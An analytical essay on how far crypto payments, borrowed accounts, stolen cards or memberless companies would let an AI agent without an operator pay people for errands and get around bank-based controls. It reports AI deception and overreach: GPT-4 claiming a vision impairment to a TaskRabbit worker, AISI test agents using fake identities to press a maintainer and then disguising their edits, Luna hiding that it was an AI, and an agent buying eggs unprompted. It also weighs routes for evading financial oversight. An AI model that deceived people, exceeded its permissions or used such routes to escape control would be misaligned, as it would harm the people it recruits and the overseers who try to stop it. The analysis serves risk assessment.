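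How much a permissionless payment rail helps a handler recruit someone depends on when the money moves. The rail made the difference if the handler paid in advance, the recruit would have refused without the advance, and no courier with cash or friend with a bank account could have delivered the money instead. If the handler promised tokens and never sent them, the handler could equally have promised dollars. A court case in which someone was "promised cryptocurrency" is therefore poor evidence about payment rails without knowing whether the money arrived and what the recruit would otherwise have accepted.

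A handler who wants the same person to act five times has to pay after the first act, and each bank transfer would add a record and another chance for a bank to ask questions. Permissionless payments could plausibly lead the person to act more times, even if they do little to bring about the first act.

An AI would be in a similar position to the handler, but it can talk to hundreds of candidates at once and never gets bored. It also has no reputation unless it builds one. Because it has no colleagues who could hand over cash in person, tokens are more useful to it than to an intelligence service or a criminal gang.

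### Screening by the platform

A labour platform is an intermediary that can refuse a job however the employer plans to pay. RentAHuman showed little sign of refusing jobs in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar found posts asking for 100 new accounts with shared passwords, which stayed up for as long as intended. Several problematic posts had the site's "certified" badge.

They then tried seven simple rules on the 303 posts. The rules look for:

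- requests to create accounts
- shared passwords or logins
- contact or payment outside the site
- help with one-time passcodes
- demands for confidentiality or impersonation
- many places at a low price
- paid following on social media

Together, the rules flagged 52 different posts, of which the researchers had judged 51 abusive and one innocent. The rule about many places at a low price caught the most posts, 35, and also flagged the innocent one. The rule about outside contact caught 18 posts that directed workers to WhatsApp, Telegram or Snapchat.

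This result is too favourable to use as a forecast. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the posts, so they knew which posts the rules had to catch. They say this order avoids circularity, and it did keep the rules from influencing most of the labels. However, they changed their minds about two borderline posts after the rules flagged them, and they left obvious tests and spam out of the count of mistakes. A fairer trial would apply the same rules to the following month's posts. Mehta and Deshkumar accept that a careful poster could evade the rules by rewording a request, splitting a large job into small ones or using the site's own messages.

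Still, crude rules would probably stop most of the abuse, because most of it was crude, but they would not catch a job whose text looks innocent. "Phone this number and ask when it opens" breaks no rule, and neither would "receive this parcel and mix the contents as described" if the description made it look like a school experiment. To catch a plan split into such jobs, a platform would have to connect work that different people do under different account names, perhaps on different sites.

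Mehta and Deshkumar also propose limits on how fast an account can post, human approval for risky jobs, honest labels for automated employers, and a lock that stops hirers from withdrawing the money once people have applied. The lock would help an honest AI recruit workers, because they could trust the AI more. All four measures apply equally to jobs paid for by card.

An agent can avoid a platform's rules by writing to people directly and sending money to their wallets. But it then loses access to the platform's list of 787,000 people who have said they want odd jobs, and to the escrow that makes a stranger's offer credible. It also has to find a worker, such as a photographer, by itself.

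### What is in short supply

Plenty of people are available for lawful errands. In February, there were thousands of them for every agent, and dozens applied for a typical job. Payment was not a major obstacle either, since RentAHuman handled it first in tokens and then through Stripe. Trust is scarcer, since some workers have gone unpaid, but this has not stopped people from working.

Supervision seems to be what these employers lack most. Lobsty Klawfman could not view the film it had paid for, and its handlers had to tell it that the moment of release was missing. They also stepped in a few times to make sure that candidates would treat the lobster properly. The agent that ordered the flowers only repeated its question every half hour. One automated system that ordered telephone checks gave a result address beginning with 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer being used, so a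 worker at home would have sent the answer to their own computer.

Poor supervision has a greater effect on longer plans. If a plan has five errands and each worker has an 80% chance of doing the job properly, all five succeed about a third of the time. If the AI notices each failure and can hire one replacement per errand, the chance of success rises to 96% for each errand and about 82% for the plan. Paying with a token instead of a card changes these odds only if the card payment would have failed.

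Part of this shortage is temporary. Many models can examine pictures and video, so the lobster episode reflects how anonymous handlers set up one agent in March 2026. Agents have improved since, and developers are working on the remaining problems. *RentAHuman*, a profile published by the company's investor Y Combinator, mentions data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat, and lists learning how agents "recover from operational failures" among the purposes. Faked evidence will be harder to deal with, because a better model can also help the worker fake it.

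For a serious crime, the main obstacle is probably finding someone willing to do it. Most people who understand that the job is to poison someone will refuse, and neither $25 nor a guaranteed payment would change their minds. RentAHuman's figures don't measure how many would accept. An AI can avoid needing anyone willing to commit the whole crime by dividing it into innocent-looking parts, but it then needs more workers, tighter timing and more checking, so the shortage of supervision limits it again. Either way, the means of payment is an obstacle only if the AI has no operator's account to use or wants the same people to come back.

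## Whether human collaborators, stolen cards or front companies offer the same access

Sceptics of the cryptocurrency argument point out that an AI could use its operator's card, recruit a human helper, steal a card or set up a company. If one of these routes nearly always works, s is close to 1 and permissionless rails hardly matter. But a route may fail because a person refuses to help, because it requires a legal name the AI does not have, or because it takes longer than the bank allows.

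An AI agent cannot open a bank account in its own name, but it can use one that a person or company has already opened. The crypto industry tends to overlook this. FinTech Weekly (2026), for example, relays an argument from the founders of two crypto exchanges that AI agents cannot use the banking system, while a crypto wallet needs only a private key.

### The operator's own accounts

A shop in San Francisco shows how much an agent can do with a company card. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents run businesses, signed a three-year lease and asked an agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there. Luna could go online, pay with a company card and spend up to $100,000. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna chose the stock, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants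 by phone. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) reports that Luna invited 20 candidates to interview and that the founders watched without intervening.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It explained that saying so in a job advert "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, writes that Luna hired two full-time workers and that another of the lab's agents hired a barista for a café. These jobs are larger commitments than the errands on RentAHuman, and neither agent seems to have needed a token.

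Both agents relied on the lab's legal identity. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers with guaranteed pay, so an applicant who checked the contract would find a real company. Luna also had plenty of money to spend. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, relaying a report by Time, says the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. The difference would pay for more than 1,500 photographs at $25 each.

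Luna acted with permission throughout, so the shop doesn't show whether an agent could hire someone secretly. The lab also watched it closely. When a worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna took no decisive action until a lab employee asked it a leading question about whether the worker was a good fit. Humans then reviewed and carried out the dismissal. People who read an agent's logs this carefully would probably notice a payment they had not approved, but few businesses have a research reason to monitor their agent so closely.

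Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, mentions a smaller case where an agent did overstep. A journalist's shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a delivery fee and tip, without asking for confirmation. An operator can guard against this by giving the agent its own card with a low limit, though $100 a month still pays for four photographs.

The operator can dispute a card payment, but Catena Labs, which develops payment systems for agents, notes that the sender of a bank wire cannot reverse it. An agent with access to a company's bank login could therefore make irreversible payments without a blockchain, although a bank may ask for extra confirmation before it sends a wire.

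This route lasts until somebody notices the payments and closes the account. It is hardly available to an AI without an operator. Such an AI might still have a former operator's card number, but the operator can cancel the card with one phone call.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person also used an account that humans supplied. ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 to see whether it could acquire resources and copy itself. In one run, the model got help from a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site. The story spread as an example of an AI deciding to hire a human and lie to them.

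ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much the researchers did for GPT-4. In the prompt, they told it that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The prompt also included a TaskRabbit login, a fake name (Mary Brown), an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no working browser, so a researcher followed its instructions to click and type, then described the results in text.

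GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account within minutes. But the login page showed another CAPTCHA. The model proposed handing the problem to another copy of itself, and a researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer.

When a second puzzle appeared, the worker asked whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers attribute this deception to the model. The worker solved the second puzzle too, and GPT-4 added a 10% tip to a bill of $28.64. By the time it returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had timed out, and the researcher ended the run.

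The test therefore shows that an AI with somebody else's card could persuade a worker who had begun to suspect something, but not that GPT-4 could get a card, pass an identity check or think of hiring someone. Current models are far more capable, and Luna needed much less help three years later, but humans gave Luna its account too.

### People who lend their names

An AI without an operator would need somebody else's identity. The closest large analogue is North Korea's remote IT workers, who can do skilled work online, but sanctions bar them from taking US jobs under their own names. They rely on helpers in the United States, whom prosecutors call facilitators. The facilitators provide an identity, either their own or a stolen one, receive the employer's laptop, and keep it running in a "laptop farm" at home so that the worker appears to be in the country.

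The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a multi-year scheme that used the stolen identities of at least 80 people, placed workers at more than 100 US companies and brought in more than $5 million. Northeast Herald's *North Korea’s high-tech crime ring busted* reports that a separate set of cases, which ended in five guilty pleas, involved more than 136 companies and $2.2 million. The average was roughly $50,000 a company in the first scheme and $16,000 in the second set.

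Much of the money moved through the ordinary financial system. WBUR's *U.S. brings charges in North Korean remote worker scheme* (2025) reports that companies paid salaries without knowing whom they employed, and that investigators seized financial accounts, websites and laptops. The Justice Department lists online cross-border payment platforms among the schemes' usual tools. Prosecutors said Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman whose scheme brought in more than $17 million, received some of the wages by direct deposit in her own US accounts.

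A June 2025 forfeiture complaint seeking $7.74 million in cryptocurrency alleged that blockchain companies and others had paid some of the workers their wages in stablecoins. The Justice Department also announced attempts to seize more than $15 million in virtual currency alongside the five guilty pleas, but that money came from separate heists by North Korean hackers, not from wages.

A group under some of the world's strictest financial sanctions earned millions of dollars through US payrolls, and an account that can receive a salary can also be used to pay someone, such as a photographer. This suggests that s need not be low for an AI without an operator.

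Helpers were also cheap. Cybersecurity Help's *Five plead guilty in scheme that helped North Korean IT workers* reports that three Americans whose identities brought in $1.28 million in salaries received about $3,450, $4,500 and $51,000, together less than 5% of that total. Some tasks had to be done in person, such as taking drug tests on a worker's behalf.

However, North Korea has staff to find helpers, contacts in several countries and years of practice at moving money, all of which an AI on its own would lack. Fox News reports that people in China, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan assisted the workers, and the Ukrainian broker Oleksandr Didenko sold them stolen US identities. An AI would first have to find brokers like these and persuade them to deal with it. The court cases also cover only schemes that lasted long enough to be investigated, so they are little help in estimating how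 many attempts failed at the first interview.

Helpers face a growing legal risk. National Law Review's *DOJ’s Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026) reports sentences of 108 and 92 months for the two organisers of the $5 million scheme. Two men who had hosted laptops at their homes got 18 months each, and the Justice Department said they were the seventh and eighth laptop farmers sentenced in five months. Prosecutors usually can't reach a worker in North Korea, so they arrest the person who received the laptop. They could also arrest an AI's helper, and helpers who follow these cases have reason to ask for more than $4,500.

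### Strangers who help without being paid

A helper may not know what the help is for, and may not even want money. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

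In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI's account does not mention any offer of payment.

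This is direct evidence that an agent may try to recruit human help by deception without being told to. It also shows that some approaches require little identification, because an account on a software site does not need a bank's approval. In one run, an agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. The incident therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. It is even weaker evidence that the approach works, because the maintainer did not give in.

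Deception also gives an AI less access than an account does. A stranger might approve some code or make a phone call as a favour, but few would advance a large sum to someone they know only from messages. Deception is easy to start but hard to rely on for months, because a deceived helper can stop at any time, tell others and ask a bank to recover a recent payment.

### Stolen cards

A stolen card requires no willing helper, and the bank has already checked the cardholder's identity, so an AI without an operator could in principle use one. Spending is limited to whatever remains on the card, but the bank's fraud model may decline a payment well before that limit is reached.

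Stolen cards are poorly suited to paying people, and the AI would usually also need an account on a job site. US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, so the cardholder will probably dispute the charges. A worker who loses the money as a result is unlikely to accept another job from the same client.

A stolen card is a reasonable substitute for one token payment, but a poor one for a wallet that pays the same person every week, because each payment risks getting the card blocked. If that risk were 20%, a figure invented for illustration, five payments in a row would succeed only about a third of the time. An AI with several cards could do better, but repeated use will always be harder than a single purchase.

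Using stolen cards can also depend on cryptocurrency, because criminal markets that sell card details usually take payment in tokens. An AI that bought a card there would already have made a permissionless payment. An AI could avoid this by stealing the details itself, but it would need cyber skills that would often let it steal tokens too.

### Companies with and without people in them

A front company lets whoever controls it operate under another name. Fox News reports that in one of the North Korean schemes, people in the United States set up front companies and fraudulent websites to make the workers look legitimate. The companies had human founders, who could sign forms and answer a bank's questions.

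In the United States, registering a company is easier than opening a bank account for it, because states generally do not ask who really owns the company. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make most small companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, leaving the requirement only for foreign companies that register to do business there. When a company opens an account, the bank generally has to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, as well as one person who controls it.

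An AI might act through a company that has no human owner. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, described the method in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A limited liability company (LLC) is a US business form whose owners are called members and whose rules come mostly from a private operating agreement. A person forms an LLC as its only member, with an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides and to continue after its last member leaves. The person then resigns, which leaves the LLC with no members.

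With no members left, the company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, with software making its decisions. Under the model statute that many US states have adopted, a company with no members for 90 days normally dissolves, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this. The software would control a legal person, which in practice is much the same as being one. The company could sue a photographer for keeping the money, whereas an AI with only a wallet could not.

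Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the idea further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), arguing that companies under software control would do best in crime and terrorism because the threat of prison does not deter software. Such a company could also move its registration elsewhere if one state banned it. LoPucki doubted that any government could enforce a ban alone, because states and countries compete for registrations and often do not know who controls the companies they register.

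The argument is still largely an interpretation of statutes. A court might refuse to recognise a company whose only purpose is to remove human responsibility, or order it to dissolve. The scheme also needs a human to start it and then give up ownership.

Banking is a more immediate difficulty. A company with no members has nobody to name as the person in control, so it would have to lie to the bank or find a human to take that role. An ordinary front company with one paid stand-in would therefore get an account more easily than Bayern's design. But a company without members could hold tokens without a bank, and the title of Bayern's paper already paired it with bitcoin. It would have the legal right to own property and sue, and it could pay over a permissionless network. An AI without an operator would more plausibly use this kind of company alongside cryptocurrency than instead of it.

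### The routes compared

The North Korean cases give some guide to how long helpers and front companies can last. The other durations below are rough judgements.

| Route | Who must cooperate | Identity needed | Possible spending | Can the payment be reversed? | How long it tends to last | For an AI without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's account or agent card | The operator, at the start | The operator's | Up to the limit or balance ($100,000 for Luna) | Card: yes. Wire: not by the sender | Until somebody notices | Almost closed |
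| Willing helper | A person who accepts the risk | The helper's, or a stolen one | The helper's balance, plus any wages that arrive | Sometimes, if the helper asks the bank | Months or years | Open if it can recruit the helper |
| Deceived helper | A person who misunderstands the purpose | The helper's | Usually small | Sometimes, if the helper asks the bank | Until the helper grows suspicious | Open, but unreliable |
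| Stolen card | Nobody knowingly | The cardholder's | Up to the card limit, often less | Yes, by the cardholder | Hours to weeks | Open if it can get a card |
| Front company with a human stand-in | The stand-in, and a bank that accepts them | The stand-in's | The company's balance | As for an operator's account | Months or years | Needs a helper first |
| Company with no members | A founder who then leaves | A human's, if it wants a bank account | Mostly whatever it holds in tokens | Tokens: not by the payer | Unknown | Needs a founder first |

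An AI that misuses its operator's accounts can start at the top of this table, and it rarely needs the other routes to make a single small payment. An AI without an operator has several routes that might work, but nearly all the durable ones involve a person who knowingly takes part. If it can't use cryptocurrency, whether it can pay people depends largely on whether it can recruit such a person.

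### The first helper

A helper with a bank account can pay other people on an AI's behalf, but someone has to pay the helper. If an AI without an operator recruits its first helper with tokens, the helper's account is a benefit of the crypto route, not a substitute for it. Counting the account in s would obscure the role of the tokens. An AI might pay a helper $500 in stablecoins to open an account that later sends $50,000 through ordinary banks. In a tally of payments by rail, cryptocurrency would make up about 1% of the total, even though the bank payments might not have happened without it.

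The usual reply is that the first helper does not have to be paid in advance. People on RentAHuman did errands before being paid, and one rented a boat to release a lobster. The TaskRabbit worker solved both CAPTCHAs after logging the job as finished. But these were small favours, and someone who lends a stranger a bank account risks far more than an evening's work.

A share of later income works better for larger favours. Suppose an AI does remote work that pays $5,000 a month into a helper's account, and the helper keeps $1,000. The AI needs no money to start, because the employer supplies it. The helper could steal the other $4,000 in any month, but would then lose $1,000 every month after that. The helper therefore gains by staying honest if they expect the arrangement to last more than another four months. North Korea's workers have received income through borrowed identities at scale,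 though a helper might be more afraid to cheat a government than a program.

The AI still has to find somebody who agrees before somebody reports it. Suppose that of every hundred strangers it approaches, two would help in return for a promise and one would report it in a way that ends the attempt. The AI's chance of finding a helper first is then two in three. If an advance payment in tokens doubles the number who agree, the chance rises to four in five. With these invented figures, cryptocurrency raises the chance of recruitment by a fifth but is not essential.

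Paying in advance matters much more if almost nobody would help on a promise of payment alone, and hardly at all if many people would help because they like the AI or believe in its cause. The AISI incident was one failed attempt at persuasion, and the TaskRabbit test was one success in which the AI had a card to pay with. Neither comes close to measuring how many people would let an AI use their bank account before it could pay them.

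### Control through the banks

If most routes into the financial system pass through institutions, those institutions could supervise AI agents. Denton, who works on payment operations at the Bank of England, proposes this on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff give their own views. He argues that an AI's financial activity is measurable and passes through a small number of institutions, so authorities can watch it and cut it off. An agent may run on computers in several countries with no single off-switch, but withdrawing its access to banks and card networks could act as what he calls a de facto "kill switch".

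He suggests five possible controls:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the interfaces through which agents reach financial services
- limits on the purpose, number or value of their payments
- a system for flagging unusual payments and passing them to someone for review
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in dangerous situations

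Denton would apply these rules only to agents, leaving people's control over their own money unchanged. He also likes that authorities could relax the rules if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated.

The proposal would mostly cover AIs working openly for operators who are willing to register. A payment limit would have constrained Luna, and a flag might have caught the egg purchase. The proposal is weaker against an AI that uses a person's account without saying so, because a bank cannot easily tell who or what entered the instruction. In the North Korean cases, the employers' banks presumably saw ordinary salaries going to people with ordinary names.

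A permissionless payment system weakens the proposal further, since no institution can cancel a private key. Denton acknowledges that agents could make pseudonymous payments in crypto, but replies that most economic activity still involves regulated finance, that authorities can monitor the points where tokens are exchanged for ordinary money, and that even decentralised networks tend to develop central businesses, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. An exchange could refuse an agent's unregistered wallet, but the agent could still use it to pay anyone who accepted tokens.

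The formula for added risk shows how much a crypto route weakens the authorities' controls. Suppose those controls cut the chance that a substitute route works from 90% to 50%. Without a crypto route, the AI's chance of being able to pay someone falls by 40 percentage points. If a crypto route works independently 60% of the time, the chance falls only from 96% to 80%, or 16 points. The crypto route cancels 60% of the controls' benefit, whatever the size of the cut. The controls still help, but they work best against agents that have no crypto wallet.

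Regulators could recover some of that loss by pursuing the people who help the AI or accept its payments. A helper who sends the AI's money through a bank has a name and an address, and the threat of prison can deter them even when nobody can find the AI. The same is true of a photographer who accepts tokens and then has to exchange them for dollars to pay the rent.

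## Whether cashing out limits what an AI could buy

Few landlords, power companies or tax offices accept tokens. The usual objection is that even an AI with many tokens can therefore buy very little until someone exchanges them for dollars, and exchanges check who their customers are. Marino and Juels concede that converting tokens to dollars gives authorities some control, but reply that some exchanges enforce the checks badly and that the growth of stablecoins may reduce the need for exchanges.

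The objection also assumes that the AI itself needs dollars. When it pays a photographer 25 USDC, the photographer converts the payment to dollars, perhaps through an exchange account opened years earlier, so the identity check applies to the photographer.

### Who does the cashing out

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that a stablecoin issuer typically redeems tokens only for its direct customers, mostly exchanges and institutions that have passed its checks. A photographer with 25 USDC usually has to sell them on an exchange or to another person, or spend them.

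The same report describes a case in which Indians working in scam centres in Southeast Asia were paid in cash and sent their wages home through a payment company in the region. The money reached an Indian exchange as USDT, and the account holders immediately sold it for rupees, withdrew the rupees to their banks and did nothing else with the accounts. The exchange became suspicious because the customers all behaved alike, their internet addresses led back to Southeast Asia, and several had logged in from the same device.

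The workers had been cashing out until the exchange noticed the pattern. An AI that hired one photographer would create no such pattern. If it hired a hundred people who all opened accounts in the same month and sold their tokens on payday, an exchange might notice, but it would question those people first.

### Lobstar Wilde and the missing buyers

Even with access to an exchange, a seller gets a good price only if the token is liquid, meaning that enough buyers will take it at about the quoted price.

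Lobstar Wilde is the agent that gave away its tokens by mistake. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave it $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and told it to make $1 million. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers created a token called LOBSTAR and put 5% of the supply in the agent's wallet. Someone on X then asked the agent for 4 SOL, supposedly to treat an uncle who had caught tetanus from a lobster.

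After its previous session crashed, the agent no longer remembered that it already held LOBSTAR. It bought a small amount to give away, saw about 52 million tokens in its wallet, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent the full amount.

Marino and Juels put the intended gift at $100, SolanaFloor at $300 to $320, and the agent's own post at $4. Marino and Juels write that the mistake raised the price of SOL by 32%, but Whale Alert reports that rise for LOBSTAR, the token the agent actually sent. SOL has a large market in which $441,000 worth would have been easy to sell, whereas LOBSTAR was a few days old.

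The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for about $40,000, or nine cents for each dollar of quoted value. CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request* reports that the market had only about $300,000 of liquidity at the time. MEXC's *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the proceeds, but Whale Alert says the $40,000 sale is visible on the blockchain. Whale Alert also says the recipient sold only part of the tokens.

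LOBSTAR traded in an automatic pool, which holds two tokens and swaps one for the other. In the most common design, the pool sets its price so that multiplying its two balances always gives the same number. If the pool holds R dollars' worth of the other token, and somebody sells tokens with a quoted value of V, the seller receives:

proceeds = R·V/(R + V)

If half of the $300,000 was in the other token, LOBSTAR with a quoted value of $441,000 would sell for about $112,000. The recipient got less than that, perhaps because other holders were selling too. No amount of LOBSTAR could sell for more than $150,000, but a $320 gift would have sold for about $319.

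Thin markets therefore don't stop an AI from paying for errands. After the mistake, Lobstar Wilde asked users to write poems or visit landmarks and sent a total of about $500 in its own token, LOBSTAR, to those who provided evidence. Many of them were probably fans or speculators, so an ordinary photographer might not have accepted the same payment.

For larger purchases, an AI would need a token it could sell in large amounts without lowering the price much. FATF reports that $156 billion of stablecoins changed hands in 24 hours in October 2025, so an AI could sell $441,000 in USDC for nearly the full amount. Anyone who wanted dollars in a bank account would still need an off-ramp, a service that converts crypto into ordinary money.

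### Three sizes of purchase

The table gives rough judgements about ordinary practice in rich countries.

| | $25 errand | $5,000 job | $1 million project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | One person | A contractor or small firm | Landlord, suppliers, utilities and staff |
| Does the seller accept stablecoins? | Some do | A few do, directly or through a payment company | Some suppliers might; most others won't |
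| Who cashes out? | The hired person | The seller or its payment company | A company acting for the AI |
| Who checks identity? | The hired person's exchange | The seller's exchange or payment company | Exchange, bank, landlord and insurer |
| What does the seller ask the customer? | Almost nothing | A billing name and delivery address | A registered company, its accounts and a person to sign |

For a $25 errand, cashing out is mostly a nuisance. A photographer who already has an exchange account can sell 25 USDC in a few minutes, but one without an account may have to submit a passport and a selfie. That is a lot of trouble for one job but not for twenty. A $2 withdrawal fee also matters less over many jobs, since it takes 8% of a single payment but 0.4% of twenty payments withdrawn together. Waiting to withdraw is easier with a stablecoin because its value should not change much.

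For the $5,000 job, suppose the AI wants a small workshop to make a metal part from a drawing. The workshop would normally send an invoice and expect a bank transfer or card payment. FATF notes that payment companies and card networks can provide stablecoin payments for merchants, so a payment company could take the AI's tokens and pay the workshop in dollars. The company would check the workshop, its customer, but might know the payer only as a blockchain address.

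A workshop usually has no legal duty to check a customer's identity before making an ordinary part. It wants a name for the invoice, but if the customer pays in advance, it has little reason to check that the name is real. The delivery address is harder to fake because someone has to be there to receive the parcel, and the AI would probably need to hire another person to do that.

Some large companies have started to block AI agents regardless of how they pay. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, two weeks after its launch in September, and that the bank JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from customer accounts. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an AI. The Boston company Proof offers a protocol, x401, that lets a website require an agent to show that it represents someone whose identity has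 been checked against a government document.

If sellers widely adopted such checks, an AI without an operator could have plenty of tokens and still be unable to complete a purchase. The checks would mainly affect websites, though. A workshop that takes orders by email would have little reason to suspect that the customer was an AI.

### Equipment and premises for $1 million

Suppose the AI wants to set up its own workshop and budgets $300,000 for machines, $200,000 for premises, $350,000 for wages and $150,000 for power, insurance and taxes. The landlord will probably ask for a company name, accounts, perhaps a guarantor, and someone to sign the lease. Andon Labs, for example, signed the lease for the shop that its agent Luna ran. A supplier of advanced machines may have to ask who will use them and where, because governments control some exports. The insurer needs a legal person to insure,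 and the tax office expects payroll taxes in the national currency.

Exchanging the tokens for dollars wouldn't remove these obstacles. An AI that somehow had $1 million in a bank account, but no company and nobody to sign for it, still wouldn't get the lease. For purchases this large, the sellers' questions may be a bigger obstacle than the exchange's identity check.

Some large purchases avoid both. FATF cites an assessment by a group of governments monitoring sanctions on North Korea that the country's main weapons-trading organisation had used USDT in deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper. Iranian buyers have used cryptocurrency to obtain drone components, and drug traffickers pay overseas suppliers of chemicals in stablecoins. These sellers don't need the buyer to cash out first, and FATF notes that stablecoins are easier to move across borders than cash.

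The buyers in these cases had the backing of governments or criminal networks and dealt with sellers willing to break the law. An AI on its own would have to find such sellers and trust them with a large payment it could not reverse. It might get copper or drone parts this way, but would still have nowhere to store them.

The practical alternative is a front company with a human stand-in, which can cash out and pay every supplier in dollars. The AI needs only one such company, but the whole project then depends on it. If a bank closes the company's account, the rent, wages and power bills go unpaid. An exchange is also likely to ask where $1 million came from. Cashing it out in smaller amounts to avoid this would be slow, taking nearly four years at $5,000 a week.

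### Where people accept stablecoins

About $316 billion in stablecoins was in circulation by October 2025. But in an analysis cited by FATF, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors financial stability in the EU, questions how much of the activity is payments and attributes the size of the market to trading in other cryptocurrencies.

FATF reports that people in countries with weak or unstable currencies use stablecoins to store value. A photographer in Argentina, where inflation has repeatedly destroyed savings, might prefer 25 USDC to the equivalent in pesos and not want to cash out. A photographer in San Francisco already has dollars and would gain little from holding USDC instead.

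The law also varies by country. FATF (2026) covers 144 countries and territories in its July update on how countries apply its standards. Of these, 95 permit cryptocurrency businesses, 12 ban some activities, 21 ban all of them and 16 have not decided. Bans are more common in the Middle East and North Africa than elsewhere.

Partial bans often prohibit payments but allow trading. Türkiye's central bank, for example, has prohibited payments in crypto-assets since 2021, so a shop can't lawfully accept tokens, but a photographer in Istanbul can sell them for lira at a licensed exchange. A photographer in Egypt or China, which have full bans, has no licensed exchange at home to use. FATF warns that such bans are difficult to enforce, so some people there may still accept tokens and sell them informally.

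Evidence on stablecoin wages is much weaker than evidence on the law. North Korea's remote workers and RentAHuman's first workers are individual cases that don't show how common such wages are in any region. FATF tried to measure direct transfers between private wallets but could not settle on a definitive figure because the data companies' estimates differed too much. Only 31 of 133 countries and territories said they collect and assess data on these transfers.

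### What the rules require

The US GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027, allows only approved companies to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. These issuers must back their tokens with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets, report on those reserves every month and check their customers' identities. They must also be able to freeze tokens when the law requires it. From July 2028, exchanges generally may not offer Americans stablecoins from unapproved issuers. Older rules already required US exchanges to identify their customers.

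The Act exempts direct transfers between two individuals acting for themselves, and wallets in which people keep their own tokens. An AI is not an individual, so the first exemption might not apply to it. This probably makes little difference, because the Act restricts issuers and service providers, and an AI paying a photographer from its own wallet is neither.

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoin issuers since June 2024 and to exchanges since December 2024, though some existing exchanges had until July 2026 to get authorisation. Only banks and licensed electronic-money companies may issue stablecoins tied to a single currency. Holders can redeem these tokens at face value at any time, so in principle a photographer in Vienna could redeem them with the issuer instead of using an exchange. The issuer would then check the photographer's identity.

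A companion EU regulation requires exchanges to collect details of the sender and recipient of each transfer. If more than €1,000 arrives from a private wallet, the exchange must also assess whether the wallet belongs to its customer. A photographer paid €25 might therefore have to name a client known only by a username, and a contractor paid €5,000 would also face questions about who owns the sending wallet. Neither regulation covers a transfer between two private wallets with no company involved, and MiCA also excludes fully decentralised services.

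Under FATF's standards, every country should license exchanges, supervise them and apply the "Travel Rule", which requires an exchange to send information about the payer and payee with a transfer. In the latest survey, 91 of 109 respondents had passed a law on the Travel Rule, but 55 of those 91 had taken no supervisory or enforcement action over it. These answers are self-reported. In its own assessments, FATF rated only 52 of 149 countries and territories compliant or largely compliant with its cryptocurrency standards.

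Exchanges based abroad create another gap. Some offer services in countries where they have no licence, and some relax identity checks to attract customers. Only about a third of the countries and territories that require licences from local exchanges also require them from some foreign ones.

FATF's rules mostly apply to intermediaries, so they do not cover a direct payment from an AI's wallet to a photographer's. Fifty-eight of the 66 countries and territories that assessed the risk of direct transfers rated it high.

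### Where the bottleneck holds

Cashing out does little to limit $25 errands where people can open an exchange account, and even less where they want to save in dollars. In countries with full bans, though, people need informal buyers or foreign exchanges to cash out even a small payment. The limit gets stronger as payments grow. In the EU, for example, the extra checks start at €1,000. A $1 million project faces a strong limit almost everywhere because it needs a company that banks and landlords will accept.

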